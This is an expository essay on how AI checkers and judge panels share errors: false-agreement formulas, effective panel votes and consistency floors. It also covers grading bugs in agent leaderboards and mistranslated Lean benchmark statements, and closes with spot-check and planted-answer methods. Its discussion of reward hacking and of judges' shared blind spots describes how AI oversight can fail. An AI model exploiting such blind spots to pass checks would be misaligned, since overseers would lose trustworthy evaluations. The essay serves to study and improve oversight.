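*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines false agreement as two checkers accepting the same false claim. The rate of false agreement depends on how often each checker errs and how strongly their errors are correlated.

Consider only the false claims. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and let p₁ be the average of E₁. Define E₂ and p₂ in the same way for the second checker. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging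 gives

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Here are some results for two equally accurate checkers:

| False claims each one accepts | ρ | False claims both accept | Share of one checker's errors that the other misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
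| 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 5.6% | 28% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 44% |

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to 3.7%. If each checker instead accepts 20% of false claims, the rate is 5.6% even with a correlation of only 0.1. Choosing less correlated checkers can therefore increase false agreement if they are also less accurate.

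### How many votes a panel is worth

Researchers often have a panel of models grade answers and vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures such a panel with a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys in 1965.

Suppose that k judges' errors each have variance σ² and that the average correlation between pairs is φ. Adding up the k variances and the k(k − 1) covariances, then dividing by k², gives the variance of the judges' average error:

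[kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] / k² = σ² [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

so this is the effective number of votes. Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, with an average correlation of 0.391. That gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

| Judges | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
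| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, so no panel with Kohli's average correlation can have more than about 2.6. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to any group of evaluators, including hiring panels and peer reviewers. Twelve people whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent people would. The random noise in their average still falls to 29% of one person's, so the average looks precise, like the average of ten weighings on a balance that reads half a gram too high.

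Kohli tested the panel on four tasks with known or widely agreed answers. In two, a judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For all but the last task in the table, the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

| Task | Panel's vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
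| Same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The nine judges all chose the same label for 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels, so the panel at least showed some disagreement.

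Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since 100 people don't always agree either. But when Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth just 2.67 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising φ to 0.456, much as reasoning made one model's wrong answers match more often in Althoubi's study. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped, even though some had access to the right answers. The best reliable method closed 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent judges.

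The judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken them, so φ may be different today. Anyone with a set of marked answers can measure φ for a new panel.

### Contradictions and flips

Measuring correlation requires known answers, which are often missing when people most need a checker. Gorbett and colleagues asked how much shared error someone can prove without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each checker about both separately. For the numbers 61 and 72, a checker that wrongly accepts "61 is larger" can do so in two ways:

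| "61 is smaller" | "61 is larger" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Correct |
| Accepts | Accepts | Contradiction |
| Rejects | Accepts | Flip |

If a checker accepts two contradictory claims, it must be wrong about one of them, and someone who can't do the count can still see this. If two checkers both accept both claims, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower. Suppose two checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the floor is 6% and the false-agreement rate is 10%.

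The other four could be cases where both checkers flipped the pair. Exchanging "true" and "false" throughout a pair leaves it just as consistent and every verdict unchanged, so shared flips meet the invariance condition. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no one can certify more than the floor from the verdicts alone. The only certain upper limit is the rate at which both checkers accept the same claim, since in principle all of those claims could be false.

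They tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the models' answers were read in the ordinary way, they said yes too readily and so often contradicted themselves, and the floor accounted for 71–98% of their false agreements. After an adjustment for this bias, it accounted for 30–78%. On three of the question sets, 8–37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the floor could certify only 2–11% as false. A checker trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely contradict itself, so the floor will be close to zero even if the checker shares many errors with another checker.

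Gorbett and colleagues also compared the models' written answers with probes that read their internal states. When both methods said yes equally often, false agreement occurred on 13.3% of false claims with written answers and 9.1% with probes. All of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

### Does a different model family help?

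A common precaution is to have a model from one company check a model from another. Gorbett and colleagues found that this reduces the correlation between errors but does little about false agreement. They used two kinds of probe:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
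| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Switching to a checker from a different family helped little because about half of the false agreement came from the chance term p₁p₂, which changes only if accuracy does. The rest fell by only about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair's errors is a better guide than knowing which companies made the models.

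Kohli found similar results. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Using checkers with different designs may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language models, which can reason before they answer, with "decision models", which can't. Decision models choose among fixed options and return probabilities without writing any text. Both kinds graded work such as essays and chatbot replies against a rubric, a list of criteria. Despite this difference in design, when the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the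 time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Part of this may be an offset. On six of the seven sets with graded levels, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters. They could all be stricter in the same way, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the written rubric leaves out. A shared offset would still mislead anyone who took the models' agreement as a sign that the marks were right.

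### Better models, more similar errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

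These shared errors distort grading. When a judge model marks others against its own answers, it counts a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer was wrong. They also simulated 20 employers who each interview their top quarter of applicants. With independent rankings, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none.

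Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with another measure. If c is the observed agreement between two models and c₀ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, their similarity score is

(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀).

Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models is zero when the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts. It uses the probabilities the models give each option, not just their final choices. Among 130 models, the more capable ones scored higher on this measure. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and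 Llama 3.1-70B scored 51%.

The cause is uncertain. Better models may have learned from more of the same data, or the questions they still get wrong may be the ones that mislead all models, though Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models seem to share errors, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

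Total false agreement can fall even as the checkers' errors become more similar. In the table for the formula, halving each checker's error rate from 20% to 10% reduces false agreement from 8.8% to 5.5%, even if the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But the second checker misses 55% of the first one's errors instead of 44%. As models improve, fewer errors reach the second checker, but it may catch a smaller share of them.

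### An error that all the judges share

When judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, a natural way to look for trouble is to see where they disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this can't reveal an error they all share. Leaving aside any constant bias, write judge j's score for an answer a as

rⱼ(a) = q(a) + eⱼ(a),

where q is the true quality and eⱼ is the judge's error. Now add any amount h(a) to the true quality of each answer and subtract the same amount from every judge's error. The two changes cancel, so all the scores stay the same:

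| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from three judges | 7, 8, 9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| True quality in one case | 8 | 6 |
| True quality in another case | 6 | 8 |

In the first case, the judges are right on average and A is better. In the second, they all overrate A by about two points and underrate B by the same amount, and B is better. The spread between judges is identical in both cases, and nobody can distinguish the cases using any statistic calculated from the scores.

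Shared errors do more harm when a system generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because that answer is often the one the judges overrate most. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judges' average error has variance v, the highest-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, provided the errors have no unusually long tails. With 32 answers, this bound is 2.6 standard deviations of the average error. Adding judges can reduce v, but not below the variance of the error they share.

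Measuring the error that the judges share requires an estimate of quality from outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. One anchor isn't enough unless it is exact. Suppose the anchor gives q + η₁, where q is the true quality and η₁ is the anchor's error, and the judges' average score is q + e. Subtracting the anchor from the average score leaves e − η₁. If the two errors are independent, the variance of this difference is Var(e) + Var(η₁), so noise in the anchor can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share.

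A second anchor with error η₂ solves this. If e, η₁ and η₂ are all independent, then

Cov(e − η₁, e − η₂) = Var(e),

because every other term is zero. If the judges' error has variance 4 and each anchor's has variance 9, one anchor alone suggests 13, while the two together give 4. The result is the typical size of the judges' error, and it doesn't identify which answers they overrated.

The method depends on the same kind of independence as the witness argument. If both anchors make exactly the judges' mistakes, both differences are zero and the judges appear perfect. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge, instead of two similar language models.

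So far, only simulations have confirmed the correction. When two learned judges from different families served as anchors, their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended requests, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended requests. On school mathematics, where exact answers are available, a guaranteed limit on the error, calculated from 80 pairs of answers, was too loose to be useful. A useful limit would take an estimated 100,000 pairs.

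### Why Tan and colleagues found so little overlap

Tan and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. In one of their pairs, the second model shared only 9.6% of the first one's repeated errors, while Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Tan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions counted | The first model repeats an error | Both models are wrong |
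| Form of answer | Free text | Multiple choice |
| What counts as a match | The second model consistently makes the same error | Both choose the same wrong option once |

All three differences lower Tan and colleagues' figure. Their count includes questions that the second model gets right, and free text allows many more wrong answers than four listed options. Requiring a consistent error also excludes questions on which the second model makes the same mistake only some of the time.

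Both figures could describe the same pair of models. Suppose one model repeats an error on 1,000 questions and a second model answers 600 of them correctly. On 240 of the other 400, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, but it does so in every sample on only 96 of those. The overlap is 240 out of 400, or 60%, by Kim and colleagues' measure, and 96 out of 1,000, or 9.6%, by Tan and colleagues' measure. The second model is well worth consulting because it would expose 760 of the 1,000 errors by disagreeing, but the other 240 would look like confirmed answers.

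The studies also seem to differ on whether reading a second model's internal states helps to find shared errors. Tan and colleagues found that it did, whereas Gorbett and colleagues found that a detector using only the better of two models slightly outperformed one using both. But Tan and colleagues got their best results for Qwen2.5-7B by relying mostly or entirely on a much larger second model. In both studies, the gain may have come from using a better model rather than from combining two.

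## Graders and formal statements that test the wrong thing

Afrin and Shihab recommend an exact test of correctness as one of the anchors for a panel of judges, because a fixed answer key isn't affected by a language model's misconceptions. But people have to write the key and the program that applies it, and if either doesn't match what they meant, every score will be exact but measure the wrong thing.

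In November 2026, Liu's *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* audited two public rankings of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), whose introductory paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, promised a shared testing system that would eliminate common implementation bugs. The other was τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tests. Liu found four errors without running any agents.

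### Episodes that never reached the grader

One of HAL's tests, TAU-bench Airline, has 50 tasks in which an agent handles flight bookings for a simulated customer. The grader compares the airline's database at the end with the state that the correct actions would have produced. HAL ran nine models in two scaffolds, which are programs that connect a model to its tools. The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to this benchmark, while the Generalist scaffold works on many. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, Generalist had an accuracy of 0.30, 13 points below Tool-Calling, and it trailed for eight of the nine models. Readers could easily conclude that being general-purpose makes an agent much less accurate.

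The gap came from the way episodes ended. The grader runs only if the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist usually finished its work, sent a closing message and quit. Unless it had already transferred the customer, nothing started the grader, and HAL's software stored the episode as a failure. Out of every 100 Generalist episodes, the results were roughly these:

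| | Episodes | Passes as published | Passes once graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded at the time | 51 | 30 | 30 |
| Never graded | 49 | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 43 |

A zero from a grader that never ran looks the same as a zero for a failed task, and an accuracy of 0.30 is believable for a hard test. To tell the two kinds of zero apart, Liu used the raw logs to replay each agent's tool calls in a copy of the airline's database, then applied the benchmark's own rule. Liu checked the method by re-running the grader on all 1,951 records that already had a grade, and got the recorded result every time. After the regrading, the 13-point gap became a tie. Tool-Calling's score barely changed because 98% of its episodes had already been graded.

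Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database. The benchmark passes any episode on these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent did nothing useful. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, though all 23 of the newly passed episodes contain the required change. Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models. The audit removes the evidence for a large penalty, but it doesn't establish that the two scaffolds are equally good.

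The answer keys also contain errors. According to HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or description. A shorter version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, omits them. Some keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids it to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would fail those cancellation tasks however carefully someone ran the grader.

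### Doubled costs, borrowed actions and a bad re-grade

HAL also publishes what each run cost. A call to a model often passes through two layers of software that each log the same usage, and HAL's program added both logs together. Of 134 runs with logs, the program counted exactly double the true usage for 70 and the right amount for 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. Costs in an earlier copy of the *TAU-bench Airline* table range from $0.31 to $180.49, so either figure would have looked normal.

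Only some costs were doubled, depending on how each run connected to its model, so some agents looked more wasteful than others that had spent just as much. If every cost had doubled, the ranking would have stayed the same, just as the surveyor's loop still closed with a faulty rod. Liu found the doubling by adding up only the outermost call in each pair, which gave exactly half the recorded cost.

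The third error was in the records of what the agents did. The grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and performing the correct actions itself. It did this in the agent's environment, which added the grader's actions to the agent's record. Liu compared the records with the tool calls in the models' raw output and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. Anyone who trains a model on these records is partly training it on the grader's correct actions.

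These extra actions are harder to remove than they seem. In the first analysis, Liu assumed they always came at the end of a record and so missed 73 episodes where they were in the middle. Liu had to publish a correction.

The fourth error occurred in τ²-bench, which lets people re-grade saved episodes with newer code. In some of its telecom tests, the agent works in "solo mode", without a simulated customer. The re-grading program detected this mode by checking for one agent name, but four files had a slightly different name. For those files, it rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, so every recorded action that used those tools failed. It printed a warning for each failed call but raised no error and still printed a score. The four scores dropped by 59 to 82 points, one from 0.99 to 0.17. A file with the recognised name kept its original score, which showed that the name check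 was at fault.

Even a correct change to a grader can reorder a ranking. After τ²-bench's developers announced fixes to the grading of its banking tasks, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The developers also revised the criteria for 14 airline tasks, which changed 77 of 800 results in older files, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail. Re-graded and older scores can appear in the same column even though they were graded differently.

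Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and had added notes to the site. According to the notes, the costs are too high by uneven amounts, Generalist's scores are only a lower bound, and users should remove the grader's actions from the records. As of 3 November, the costs, scores and archives had not changed, the τ²-bench maintainers had not replied, and a volunteer's fix for the name check was still waiting for approval.

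One extra number would have exposed most of these errors. A reader who saw "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have asked about the other 49%. Liu recommends publishing the graded share, the ratio of total logged usage to outermost usage, a label showing who performed each action, and the grader version used for each score.

### What a proof checker establishes

In formal proof, a mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows and that the steps establish the statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes the result as mathematical certainty about the formal statement. The kernel does not check whether that statement means the same as the problem in the textbook.

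Subtraction often causes trouble. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 2 − 3 gives 0. In FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 problems, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one about two sets. The first set contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, and the second contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. The task is to prove that the second set contains all of the first and at least one other number.

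| a or b | a² + 1 | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 37 | 17 | 17 |

In ordinary arithmetic the claim is true, because the second set contains everything in the first set and also the number 1. The Lean formula looks the same as the one in the textbook, but in Lean b² − 4b stops at zero for b below 4, so the second set contains neither 1 nor 2. The first set still contains 2, so the formal claim is false, and the first set now contains the second.

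The same rule makes other problems trivial. Proving that n² − 6n + 9 is never negative normally requires noticing that it equals (n − 3)². In Lean's natural numbers, no expression is ever negative, so the statement is automatically true.

An index that is off by one can have a subtler effect. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, describe a case from FormalSLT, a library of results about statistical learning. The theorem is easiest to picture as a series of fair bets. Let Xₖ be the gain in round k and Fₖ everything known before that round. The gain should become known only after the round, and its average, given Fₖ, should be zero. The Lean version had an index one too low, so it required the gain to be known before the round. The average of a known amount is the amount itself, so

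Xₖ = E[Xₖ | Fₖ] = 0.

The proof was correct, but the theorem covered only games in which nobody wins or loses anything. A developer on the project noticed this and fixed the definition.

### How often the statement differs

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) reviewed miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems, and found that the formal and informal versions differed in more than half of them. They corrected over 300 formal statements, 16 of which had been impossible to prove. Many of the others were easier than the original problem, for instance because they omitted part of the question.

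Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F and FormalMATH. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 796 of them about subtraction on natural numbers. Most of the 4,833 are only possible faults, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total isn't an error rate. But 398 warnings came with a computer-checkable certificate, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

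Wrong statements can raise or lower a benchmark's scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible statements. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Statements that are too weak raise scores, because a prover gets credit for solving an easier problem. The two kinds of error can partly cancel and leave a total that looks reasonable.

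Research problems are harder to state than exercises. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's library of 7,559 formal statements, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. Every statement goes through human review, but a later audit of a fixed set of 100 still found 14 that didn't match. Seven were slightly different problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

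The best-known case is problem 124 on a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved the formal version by itself. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. The proof was right. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement contained an extra condition by mistake, but the proof didn't rely on it. The more serious fault was that Erdős had left a key condition out of the original question. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that this made the question a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed the omission until Aristotle found the short proof.

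Counting solved statements can also overstate the number of solved problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom looked at nine formal statements that another AI system had resolved, which belonged to seven problems. Four of the problems were unambiguously settled and two remain open. The other counts as solved, although the answer depends on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind.

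It helps to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof, because the wording then can't be fitted to the proof. The Formal Conjectures library already contained versions of the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem when people announced solutions to them in 2026, and formal proofs of those existing statements confirmed both results. OpenAI also used the library's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem for its proof, with only technical adjustments.

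### Translating the statement back

In back-translation, a model that hasn't seen the original problem translates the Lean statement into plain language, and a second model compares the translation with the original. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, used this method on a textbook that an AI agent had formalised. They chose the two models from different families because a shared misreading would hide the error.

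Back-translation works best when something is visibly missing or extra, as when the agent defined only one of three quantities in a definition, or replaced a theorem about matrices of every size with seven theorems about sizes 1 to 7. But for the two sets above, a translator could copy out b² − 4b + 5, and the comparison would find a perfect match. The check would pass for the same reason as the fence calculation, because the translator reads the minus sign the same way as whoever wrote it.

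Ospanov and colleagues measured how far an automated judge of this kind can be off. When one translation system made up to 128 attempts per problem on the miniF2F test set, the judge accepted 97.5% of the results, while people accepted 62.7%. When the system made only one attempt, automated grading was slightly stricter than people, accepting 49.6% against their 55.3%. The extra attempts probably explain the difference, since a mistake by the judge on any one of them is enough for a wrong translation to be accepted.

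The comparison is also of little use if the same author wrote both sides. Meek and colleagues ran a more direct test on another project with 1,864 entries, using a model to compare the Lean code with the original text. For 1,834 of the entries, the only plain-language text was the AI system's description of its own code. Meek and colleagues point out that judging these entries is largely a self-consistency check.

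### Proving test cases

A mathematician can test a definition the way a programmer tests a function, by trying it on inputs with known results. Anyone who tried to prove in Lean that the second set contains 1 would fail, and would soon find the truncated subtraction. But tests with b equal to 4, 5 and 6 would all pass, so testing exposes the fault only if somebody thinks to try a case it affects.

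About 36% of the entries in Formal Conjectures are tests and basic facts of this kind. Its maintainers also run AI provers on the open problems and read the results, which mostly reveal faulty statements. An unexpectedly easy proof is a warning that the statement may be faulty. In one competition problem, the formal version assumed that a repeating sequence of letters had no period shorter than N. It did not exclude zero, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the assumption could never hold and any conclusion followed from it. This method misses statements that are wrong but still hard to prove.

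*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) relies partly on simple subject matter instead. Its 492 conjectures are about sequences of whole numbers, which leave less room for mistranslation than more elaborate objects. A person had read all 44 statements that an earlier AI system resolved and found no mistranslations. Adamczewski did not check the rest and expects some to be wrong. Wrong statements are also likely to be easier to resolve.

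### Reading by experts and by models

Expert reading is the usual last resort. *M2F* (2026), which describes the automated translation of whole textbooks, makes it the only test a statement has to pass, on the grounds that reviewing models can share the same failures. Experts can catch a condition that the textbook takes for granted and that comparing the wording would not reveal. But expert reading is slow, and readers miss things, as the 14 faulty statements in Formal Conjectures show.

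A program can direct readers to formal statements that deserve a second look. *SemantEq* (2026) describes a program that tries to certify that two formal versions of a problem imply each other. The paper used pairs that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the original text. After a review prompted mostly by the program's failure to match them, 102 pairs no longer counted as equivalent. The first readers may not have been wrong about all of these, because they had compared each statement with the text, not with another formal version. The method also needs a correct formal version to compare against, which often doesn't exist.

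Models can read far more statements than people can, but they raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of fault in 92 problems, it found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were right. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) required two judges from different model families to approve each statement. Lean accepted 87.2% of one agent's statements as well formed, while the judges approved 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected statements were mistranslations. But for two other models, a further review found only four mistranslations among 54 rejections. As translators improve, a larger share of the statements a judge rejects will be correct.

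Qiu and colleagues tested newer models on 197 cases from 18 real projects. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 82.7% of its verdicts right. With a short instruction, it caught 81% of the faulty statements, and 88% of its warnings were right. When told to analyse each statement in detail, it caught 93%, but 72% of its warnings were right. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the cases and referred only the uncertain ones to a person, so a mistake it made confidently could still be in the answer key. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which uses models to match research papers with Lean code, advises that a person confirm a favourable verdict before anyone relies on it.

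A theorem can look right but depend on a definition in another file that leaves out a condition, so a person checking it may have a lot to read. The main theorem of one project on Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, depends on 227 definitions and results, according to Qiu and colleagues. Software can narrow these down to the 14 that affect what the theorem means, but someone who knows the subject still has to read those 14.

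## Oversight designs that bring in outside information

The shop with the misaligned addresses could have found its mistake by phoning one customer. The file lists Brandt on Mill Lane, but Brandt lives on Harbour Road and knows that without looking at the file. Calling any of the other four customers would also have worked, because the slip moved every address. A call would have revealed the mistake even if the customer numbers had slipped.

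A spot check compares a few records with the world in this way. It is less reliable when an error affects only some of the records, because the shop may happen to call customers whose addresses are right. If a fraction f of the records is wrong, a randomly chosen record is right with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding an error, this must be no more than 0.05, so the shop needs

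n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

calls, rounded up.

| Share of records that are wrong | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. Even with five million customers, if 1% of the addresses are wrong, 299 random calls will probably find at least one of them. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its records are wrong.

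Checking the last record can work better than checking records at random. A deleted cell shifts every row below it, so the last record will reveal the misalignment wherever it began, unless a second error further down has moved the addresses back into place.

If an error can affect a whole batch, it helps to check every batch. *An annotated cDNA library and microarray for large-scale gene-expression studies* (Wang, Jemielity and colleagues, 2007) describes a collection of 22,560 pieces of DNA copied from the active genes of fire ants and kept in 96-well plates. To look for mistakes, the team sequenced 534 samples again, two to four from each plate, and compared the lengths of the DNA pieces with the lengths of the sequences. They found eight plates that had been sequenced upside down. Turning a plate round moves every sample to a different well, so even one check per plate should reveal it.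 A random choice of 534 samples from the whole collection would have had a better than even chance of missing at least one of the eight plates.

Spot checks can also go wrong. After an election, officials in Colorado compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the voting system's records. The Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists the likely reasons for the differences they found, including auditors entering the wrong information or retrieving the wrong ballot. Mistakes like these usually make a correct record look wrong, so they waste time more often than they hide an error.

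### When neighbours look alike

Checking a shifted record won't reveal the error if the neighbouring record has the same value. Suppose the shop sorts its list by address, and a clerk asks customers only for the first half of their postcode. If nine in ten records have the same half-postcode as their neighbour, a slip that affects every record will show up in only one call in ten, so the clerk needs 29 calls instead of one. In general, if a fraction q of records match their neighbours, f in the formula becomes f(1 − q). Asking for the full address brings q close to zero.

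*Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data* (Broman, Keller and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of more than 500 mice in which 32 had X-chromosome data that didn't fit their recorded sex. Further work showed that at least 101 of the 554 DNA samples (18%) were duplicates or had the wrong label. Most were one or two wells out of place, probably because of pipetting mistakes. The sex check missed most of the errors because neighbouring samples often came from mice of the same sex. It also couldn't detect errors in 103 mice whose X-chromosome data would have fitted either sex.

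To find the other errors, Broman and colleagues used measurements of gene activity from six tissues. Some genes come in versions that strongly affect how active they are, so a mouse's gene activity predicts which versions it has. The team compared these predictions with every DNA sample. When a sample matched another mouse much better than the one on its label, they relabeled it. They corrected 84 samples this way. After the correction, nine chromosomes showed a strong link to insulin levels, up from four.

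Broman and colleagues recommend this approach for any two tables whose rows should correspond. The shop could try it with telephone numbers, since a Leeds dialling code usually goes with a Leeds address. But if the telephone numbers shift along with the addresses, the two will still match. Broman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since every comparison would have passed if someone had swapped both the DNA and all the tissues of two mice.

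The pattern of mismatches can also show what went wrong. *Identification of Sample Processing Errors in Microbiome Studies Using Host Genetic Profiles* compares the human DNA in bacterial samples with the donors' own DNA. Four suspect samples were all in column 3 of a plate, and three of them matched the donors whose samples were immediately to their right, in column 4, so someone had probably pipetted column 4 twice.

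*Calling Sample Mix-Ups in Cancer Population Studies* (Lynch, Chin and colleagues, 2012) describes a harder case, in which none of six patients' genetic data seemed to match their gene activity. The cause became clear only from the original list of samples, which included patients outside the study. The samples for one of the two tests had shifted by one position, so that test had missed two patients in the study and included two from outside it.

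### Planted answers

Another way to bring in outside information is to plant a case with a known answer and see whether it comes out right. Suppose the shop adds a test customer to its file, with the shop's own address. The test customer's bill should then arrive at the shop. Whether this reveals a slip in the address column depends on where and when the shop adds the test customer:

| Test customer | Bill that arrives at the shop | Reveals the slip? |
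|---|---|---|
| Added before the slip, below the row where it starts | Another customer's | Yes, if someone reads the name |
| Added before the slip, above that row | The test customer's | No |
| Added after the slip | The test customer's | No |

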